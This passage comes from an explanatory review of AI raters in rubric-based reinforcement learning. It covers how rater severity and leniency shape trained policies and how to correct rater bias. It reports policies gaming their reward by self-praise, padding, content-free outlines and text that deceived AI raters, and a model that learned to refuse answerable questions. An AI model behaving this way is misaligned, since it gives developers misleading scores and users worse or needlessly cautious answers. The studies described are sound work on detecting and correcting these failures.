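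The second policy learned from the larger model differently, by matching the larger model's predictions for each next word of the policy's own answers. Regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889, partly because the search flagged just 1.7% of its responses, and regrading them could lower the average by at most about 0.017. Still, both policies trained with the same rater, so a lenient rater does not push every policy towards the same trick. The first policy may have picked up the habit of praising its answers from the larger model. In another run, where the larger model was not instructed to maximise its score, the policy learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

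### When the rubric is at fault

A rater can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B. When the three reference raters used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

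About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults. The policy learned to include more, so its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A stricter rater can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. However, overall quality on medical questions fell less with a better rater, by 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B compared with 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini.

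*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up the scores on individual criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage, the usual measure of success, is the score on each question's detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

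| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The standard method raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

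The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. An answer could therefore lose its key advice, gain a technical term and still score higher. In training, the policy learned to favor extra items, even when they buried the advice that mattered.

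Shorter answers did not solve the problem, but changing how the criteria counted partly did. A stricter rule, which gives credit only when every criterion in a group is met, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Strictness is probably not the reason, because a single overall score and a version with rewritten groups and partial credit (36.3) both did at least as well. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. None came close to the untrained model, although that model scored high partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed rubrics required.

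The harm also depends on the subject. Two reference raters compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%. In dialogue and creative writing, both preferred the trained model. They disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%, so the comparisons don't show whether training did harm there.

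### Raters that look alike in tests

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that choosing a training rater that agrees closely with a trusted one is not enough to avoid these problems. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a reference rater, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these smaller raters gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

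After this training, the two kinds of rater were much closer than before in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses. But policies trained with the immediate raters earned rising rewards from those raters and falling scores from GPT-OSS-120B, while policies trained with the reasoning raters earned very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning rater produced a better-scoring policy than training with a 14-billion-parameter immediate rater.

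The high scores were also misleading, because Liu and colleagues found on reading the responses that these policies had learned to write text that deceived GPT-OSS-120B and other AI raters. One small policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, used such text to win about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular test of creative writing. So although diverging scores are a warning, two raters' scores can rise together without the writing improving, because a policy can learn something that both overrate. The comparison of raters is also based on agreement rather than severity, so it doesn't show whether the raters that trained worse policies were more generous.

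Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, likewise found that a more accurate rater does not always train a better policy. They trained two small policies with two raters on medical and science questions. The rater either marked each criterion true or false, or rated the response on it from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies on four tests.

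Ratings from 0 to 10 led to better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 in which GPT-OSS-20B was the training rater. Most of the differences were small. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate on the longer scale, but the scale produced fewer ties, which left more score differences for group-relative training to use.

The rater was more lenient when it gave its verdict before its explanation than after it, accepting more criteria that the responses met and also more that they did not. Even so, policies trained with the verdict first had the best average in 12 of the 16 comparisons. This order also gave the highest accuracy in most settings, so the leniency itself may not have helped, but it evidently did not prevent the policies from training well.

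Zhang and colleagues also had raters judge the same responses under conservative, neutral and permissive rules, and measured how often a verdict stayed the same under all three. Ratings from 0 to 10 were more stable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Giving the verdict first was also the most stable order in seven of eight. But they applied the rules only to fixed responses, so they measured how easily a rule changes a rater's verdicts, not what a policy learns from them.

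### Different raters, similar policies

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a rater's severity may not matter much, in *QUBRIC*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B three times, each time with a different rater but the same prompts and rubrics. In a separate check of 100 verdicts against human labels, two of these raters erred in opposite directions.

| Training rater | False acceptances | False rejections | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
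|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 1 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | not reported | not reported | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 18 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three policies improved on the original model. The policy trained on scores from the lenient Qwen3-235B and the one trained on scores from the strict Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended within two points of each other on every test. Claude also scored the final results, but the policy trained on its scores did no better than the others, so bias towards that policy cannot explain the similarity.

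The rubrics' design may explain it. Zhang and colleagues wrote criteria that contain the facts a rater needs. For example, a criterion might require the response to explain that hydrogen bonding makes water expand when it freezes, instead of asking for a "scientifically accurate explanation". This leaves less room for generosity, much as a known answer did in the experiments on strict and lenient personas. They also kept only prompts on which the original model met between 20% and 50% of the criteria, so scores started well away from both ends of the scale.

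The training was also short, at 60 steps. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the decline began only around step 240. But short runs are not always safe, since most of the fall in appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* happened within 50 steps.

### How close these experiments come to a direct test

The simplest way to isolate the effect of a rater's severity would be to train copies of one policy with the same rater, changing only whether it is instructed to be strict or lenient. People or independent raters would then judge the copies. Researchers would also have to check whether the instruction shifted all scores by the same amount, since a uniform shift should cancel out in group-relative training.

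The comparisons between different raters don't isolate the effect of leniency, because the raters differ in more than severity. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini made both more false acceptances and more false rejections than GPT-OSS-120B, so leniency alone may not explain why it trained a worse policy. In *QUBRIC*, the lenient and strict raters were different models that rewarded different qualities, and any harm from leniency could have been about as large as the harm from severity.

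An experiment in *MetaRubric* comes closer. In the full version of the method, the rater scores whether the response fulfils each criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether there is evidence for it. Only the lowest score counts, so the second and third can reduce the credit but never increase it. Fan and Yoon also trained a policy without these two checks and without a related limit on rewards for unsupported claims. This policy scored 1.22 points lower on a test of medical advice and 2.59 points lower on a test with dental X-rays.

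This suggests that the stricter scoring helped. However, each version had only one training run, and the extra checks specified what the rater should look for. A general instruction to be strict doesn't, and on the programming exams it sometimes made raters give everyone zero. The experiment therefore supports penalizing missing content more than it supports being strict in general.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that altering a rater's rubric changed which responses it preferred, and that the change carried over into policies trained on its choices. This result concerns raters' preferences, not their strictness, because the raters chose between pairs of responses, and a uniform change in severity would not affect those choices.

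### When raters or criteria are too severe

Most of these studies were designed to explain undeserved credit, and they contain less evidence about undeserved rejection. The most demanding rule in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the groups of criteria into one, so a response earned credit only if it met every criterion. In about two-thirds of the groups of responses, every response then received the same reward. The resulting policy scored about the same on appropriateness as the one trained with several groups of criteria (36.9 against 36.8) but slightly lower on coverage (33.5 against 35.0). Here severity seems to have wasted training data without teaching the policy anything harmful.

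Criteria can also be impossible to meet. In one example from *QUBRIC*, a language model turned a general question about safe testosterone levels into one about the exact limit in a particular 2018 guideline, without a source for that limit. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria in the resulting rubric. When the researchers based the new question on key points from other models' answers, 10 of the 13 criteria separated better responses from worse ones.

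Some of the impossible rubrics required the response to state that it had no access to a document. The sampled responses all failed because they tried to help. A policy learns nothing from a rubric that every response fails, but if the sampled policy had occasionally declined to answer, these rubrics would have rewarded it. A badly written rubric could therefore teach excessive caution.

A strict rater may also encourage longer answers. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer responses during training, and that the resulting policy's answers hit the length limit more often. A strict rater may give higher scores to answers that spell out every point, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of Claude's strictness from that of its other preferences.

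The clearest example of excessive caution is still Yue and Vance's experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned from a strict threshold to say "I don't know" about capitals it could name. The model earned a fixed reward for declining, but in rubric-based training, a response that declines usually meets few criteria and earns little. A severe rater would therefore be more likely to cause excessive caution if the rubric gave credit for warnings or refusals, or if the rater rejected nearly everything else.

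## How severity can be corrected or made harmless

A developer who finds that an AI rater is too harsh can adjust its scores, retrain it, have it compare responses instead of scoring them, or combine it with other raters. Adjusting the scores is easiest, but it only works on errors that follow a pattern, such as taking the same number of points from every essay.

### Correcting scores with an anchor set

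The AI rater scores an anchor set, and the developer compares its scores with the trusted human ones to work out a conversion. There are three common methods:

- Offset correction subtracts the rater's average error on the anchor set from every score.
- Linear equating also matches the spread. The new score is the human average plus (score − rater's average) × (human standard deviation / rater's standard deviation).
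- Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If a 5 is higher than 80% of the AI rater's scores, it becomes the score that is higher than 80% of the human ones.

The table applies each method to the same five essays that it uses as anchors.

| Essay | Human | AI rater | Offset correction | Linear equating | Equipercentile equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9.7 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.8 | 8 |
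| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 |

Offset correction gets the average right but leaves the worst essay's score two points too high. Linear equating brings every score to within a point of the correct one. Equipercentile equating makes the scores appear perfect because the rater ranked these five essays correctly, but a conversion based on so few essays also reflects their peculiarities. None of these methods can fix the order of two essays that the rater ranked wrongly. Stretching the scores also enlarges the rater's mistakes along with the real differences between essays.

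Sunkavalli tested all three methods on Brazilian essays outside the anchor set. Without correction, the models' root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 191 points out of 1,000. Offset correction reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, linear equating reduced it to 154, which was not clearly better than offset correction, and equipercentile equating reduced it to 178. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays and from mistakes in the human scores.

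The correction made a bigger difference to Nova Lite's pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the share of essays it wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, because adding points lifts weak essays above the pass mark as well as good ones. After the correction, 26% of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions unassisted.

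Averaging repeated scores doesn't help with severity, because the rater makes the same error each time. In Sunkavalli's data, averaging three readings would cut the variation between repeated scores from 7.8% of the original variance to 2.6%, but it would not reduce the larger shares due to overall severity and to disagreements about particular essays. Lowering the temperature would also remove much of the variation between repeated scores, without extra readings.

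A correction is reliable only for work and criteria like those in the anchor set. If the rater is harsher on some kinds of work than others, the developer needs a separate correction for each kind or a statistical model that includes the difference. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a model of this type that can estimate several biases at once, including preferences for longer answers and for answers from the rater's own model family.

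### Noticing when a rater changes

A correction can become wrong when a company updates the model behind the rater. To check, a developer can have the new version score the same anchor essays as the old one and compare the scores. The developer needs human scores only to correct a change, not to detect it.

Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human scores was less efficient, detecting the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 only 77% of the time with 20 essays. A new correction based on 100 anchor essays removed that drop almost entirely on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases.

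If an AI rater scores a chatbot's answers every day and the scores fall, either the chatbot or the rater may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by mixing anchor items with fixed human scores in with the chatbot's answers. A change in the chatbot cannot affect the anchor items, so if the rater starts to score them differently, the rater has changed.

The method runs one alarm on the chatbot's scores and another on the anchor items. The anchor alarm is based on a series of imaginary bets that the gap between the rater's scores and the human ones has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair and unlikely ever to win much, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The developer can check after every score and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, here 10%. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or soon enough after the other one, the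 method attributes the fall in the chatbot's scores to the rater.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with 200 anchor items and one anchor check after every five answers. When a slightly more lenient model replaced the rater, the method detected the change in all 60 streams, typically after about 500 answers. A more lenient rater could not have set off the main alarm, which responds only to falling scores. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it made the chatbot look worse. The method correctly identified a change of rater in 110 of 120 streams and wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in the other ten. In half of the 120 streams the chatbot had also become worse, but "the rater" still counts as the right answer there, so a developer would need to check the chatbot after fixing the rater.

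The method can mislead when there are too few anchor items. With 50 items and a check every 20 answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 streams in which only the rater had become harsher. In Li's tests, a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

During training, a developer can use fixed anchor items to detect a change in the rater, but not to detect a policy that is learning to exploit the rater. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the rater, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same while the policy learned to earn more and more undeserved credit. To detect this kind of exploitation, a developer needs trusted scores for the policy's latest responses.

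### Retraining the rater

Training a rater on human marks can correct more than its average score. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, to predict the average of two human marks on each of about 3,900 answers from their two programming exams. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged.

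On students whose work was not in the training data, the models' average error fell from 5.5 to 1.9 points on the computer vision exam and from 8.0 to 3.4 on the machine learning exam. The two human markers differed by 2.8 and 5.2 points on the same students. The models' scores also covered more of the scale. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the computer vision exam had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the human scores. After training, all five models' scores had standard deviations above 7.

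The training also removed most of the damage from harsh preambles. Before training, the strict preamble that made many raters give zeros raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average error on the computer vision exam from 4.1 to 23.8 points. Afterwards, none of the three harsh preambles changed any model's error by more than 0.32 points on either exam. The lenient preamble changed errors by at most 0.39 points, except for Qwen3-Coder-30B, where the change was up to 1.81 points.

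Like frame-of-reference training for human raters, this method passes on whatever standard the examples contain, so a model trained on generous marks will learn to mark generously. Its benefits may also be partly specific to the exam used for training. Models trained on one exam usually improved on the other, but only by about half as much as models trained on that other exam. Both exams came from the same university.

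### Correcting a pass rate

When a rater only passes or fails work, a developer can correct the overall pass rate without changing any single verdict. As with pass-or-fail rewards, the observed pass rate is f + J × the true rate, where f is the rater's false-acceptance rate and J is its pass rate for correct work minus f. Therefore:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − f) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its example is a rater that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.6. If the rater passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. If it passes 84%, the corrected rate is 90%. A lenient rater can therefore make a very good model look worse than it is, because the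 model gives few wrong answers that the rater could accept and many correct ones that the rater could reject.

The developer has to estimate f and J from responses that people have also judged, and dividing by J enlarges any error in those estimates. By Lee and colleagues' formula, estimating the 50% in the example to within 5 points either way would take about 640 human verdicts, half on correct answers and half on wrong ones, even with unlimited AI verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the required rate instead of the observed one. If a model must be right 80% of the time, the rater in the example should pass 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 78%, of the model's answers.

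The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large check two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts and 33.0 points lower after both results were corrected with one shared set of error rates. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

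Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false certainty but made the estimate too imprecise to be useful. Another method measures each model's accuracy on a human-checked sample of its answers, then uses the AI verdicts only to refine that estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. When J is this low, collecting more human verdicts tells a developer more than using a better formula.

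### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

In comparative judgement, raters repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical model turns the choices into quality scores. *Pair2Score* (2026) names the Bradley–Terry model as the classic example. It sets the probability that A beats B to σ(q_A − q_B), where q is quality and σ is the same function as in the pairwise loss. As in training on pairs, a rater's overall severity cancels out, but the scores have no fixed zero point, so the choices alone can't show whether the best essay is excellent or merely better than the rest. To set a pass mark, a school would need to include some essays of known quality.

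No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, has used AI raters to make the judgements since 2025. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by two of the company's leaders, reports that the AI raters agree with human choices 82% to 83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. It adds that consistent choices aren't enough, since a rater could be consistent just by preferring longer essays.

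Comparison does not always produce a better ranking than scoring. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. In one condition it scored each paper from 1 to 10, and in another it compared papers in pairs. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of .42 and .41 with human reviewers' scores. But the direct scores were so high that almost every paper reached the cut-off of 6. As a result, direct scoring identified only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while pairwise comparison identified 66.4%.

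Most of that advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale. Huang and Zhou had stretched the results of the comparisons so that the worst paper got a 1 and the best a 10. They then repeated the test with all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off so that the method rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers. The direct scores now agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than the comparisons did (a kappa of .11 compared with .08) and needed about a quarter as many requests to the model. A conference can set the cut-off this way only if it knows roughly how many papers to reject.

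In other subjects, comparison does improve the ranking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes an experiment in which comparisons recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely did. It also notes that AI raters can favour an answer because of its position or because it is longer. Asking for each comparison in both orders reveals the position bias but not the length bias.

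### Combining raters

Averaging two raters' scores cancels their bias only if one is too lenient and the other too severe. If both score two points too high, their average is also two points too high. Most of the models in Sunkavalli's study were too severe on the Brazilian essays, so the average of all twelve would still have been about 88 points too low.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested combined raters in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions using group-relative training and several choices of rater. The table shows the model's scores out of 100 on HealthBench.

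| Training rater | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 36.4 |

Training on the plain average of the two raters' scores produced a worse policy than training on DeepSeek's scores alone. Results improved when the researchers ignored responses on which the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale. They did this by replacing the reward for each such response with the average reward of the other responses in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

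The gain may depend on careful tuning. On a subset of the medical questions, raising the limit for Gemini and DeepSeek from 30% to 35% lowered the policy's score from 33.0 to 27.3, below the 31.4 it reached when no responses were dropped. On a science test, the best combination was only 0.6 points ahead of the best single rater, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule also treats a difference in severity as a real disagreement. If one rater always scored 1.5 points lower than the other on a scale from 1 to 5, the rule would drop every response, so a developer should correct the raters' offsets first.

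If both raters approve the same bad response, there is no disagreement to detect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often AI raters make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, even allowing for some items being harder than others.

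A standard formula converts k raters whose errors have an average correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent raters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine raters with a correlation (φ) of .391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent raters. Adding more raters with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other AI raters were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. These studies cover all kinds of error, not just leniency, but they suggest that ten AI raters would protect a policy less than ten examiners protect a PACES candidate.

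### Scoring pessimistically

A developer who suspects a rater of being too generous could lower its scores as a precaution. Lowering them all equally has no effect in group-relative training, so pessimistic methods lower some scores more than others. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, bring several such methods under one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

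The average is over the possible values of the reward r, such as the scores from several raters. The number β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score.

Suppose two raters both give one response a 7, but give another a 10 and a 5. The second response has the higher average, 7.5, but with a β of 2 its pessimistic reward is 6.2, so the first response wins. If the second response got its 10 by tricking one rater, the pessimistic reward has kept the policy from learning that trick. Dropping cases where the raters disagree would have ignored the second response instead of discouraging it.

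Pessimism also penalises good work that raters are unsure about, such as an unusual but correct answer. This is why the policy trained with Yue and Vance's strictest threshold learned to refuse questions it could answer. Pessimism is therefore most useful when a false acceptance would do much more harm than a false rejection. It does not protect against errors that every rater makes confidently and in the same way.

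### Which remedy for which use

An anchor set or the pass-rate formula can remove most of the distortion from reported average scores or pass rates. A developer who compares several models needs some human verdicts on each model's answers, since the rater may be more lenient towards one of them. If readers only need to know which model is better, comparisons are enough.

Correcting scores requires more caution when there is a pass mark, because a correction that works on average can still be wrong for many individuals. A school can use an anchor set to correct the rater, then have people mark the work that scores near the pass mark. It should also check the rater again whenever the model or prompt changes.

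When filtering training data, a developer can avoid the offset by keeping a fixed share of the responses, such as the top quarter. But if only 5% of the responses are good, most of that quarter will be bad. The developer can work out how large the share should be by having people score a small sample, and should repeat this check as the policy improves.

Correcting a constant offset has no effect in ordinary group-relative training. Useful remedies change how the rater scores responses to the same prompt relative to one another. They include retraining the rater on human scores, showing it the responses side by side, and removing instructions that make it give every response zero. Correcting the offset does help when the developer multiplies the rating by another term or gives a fixed reward for "I don't know".
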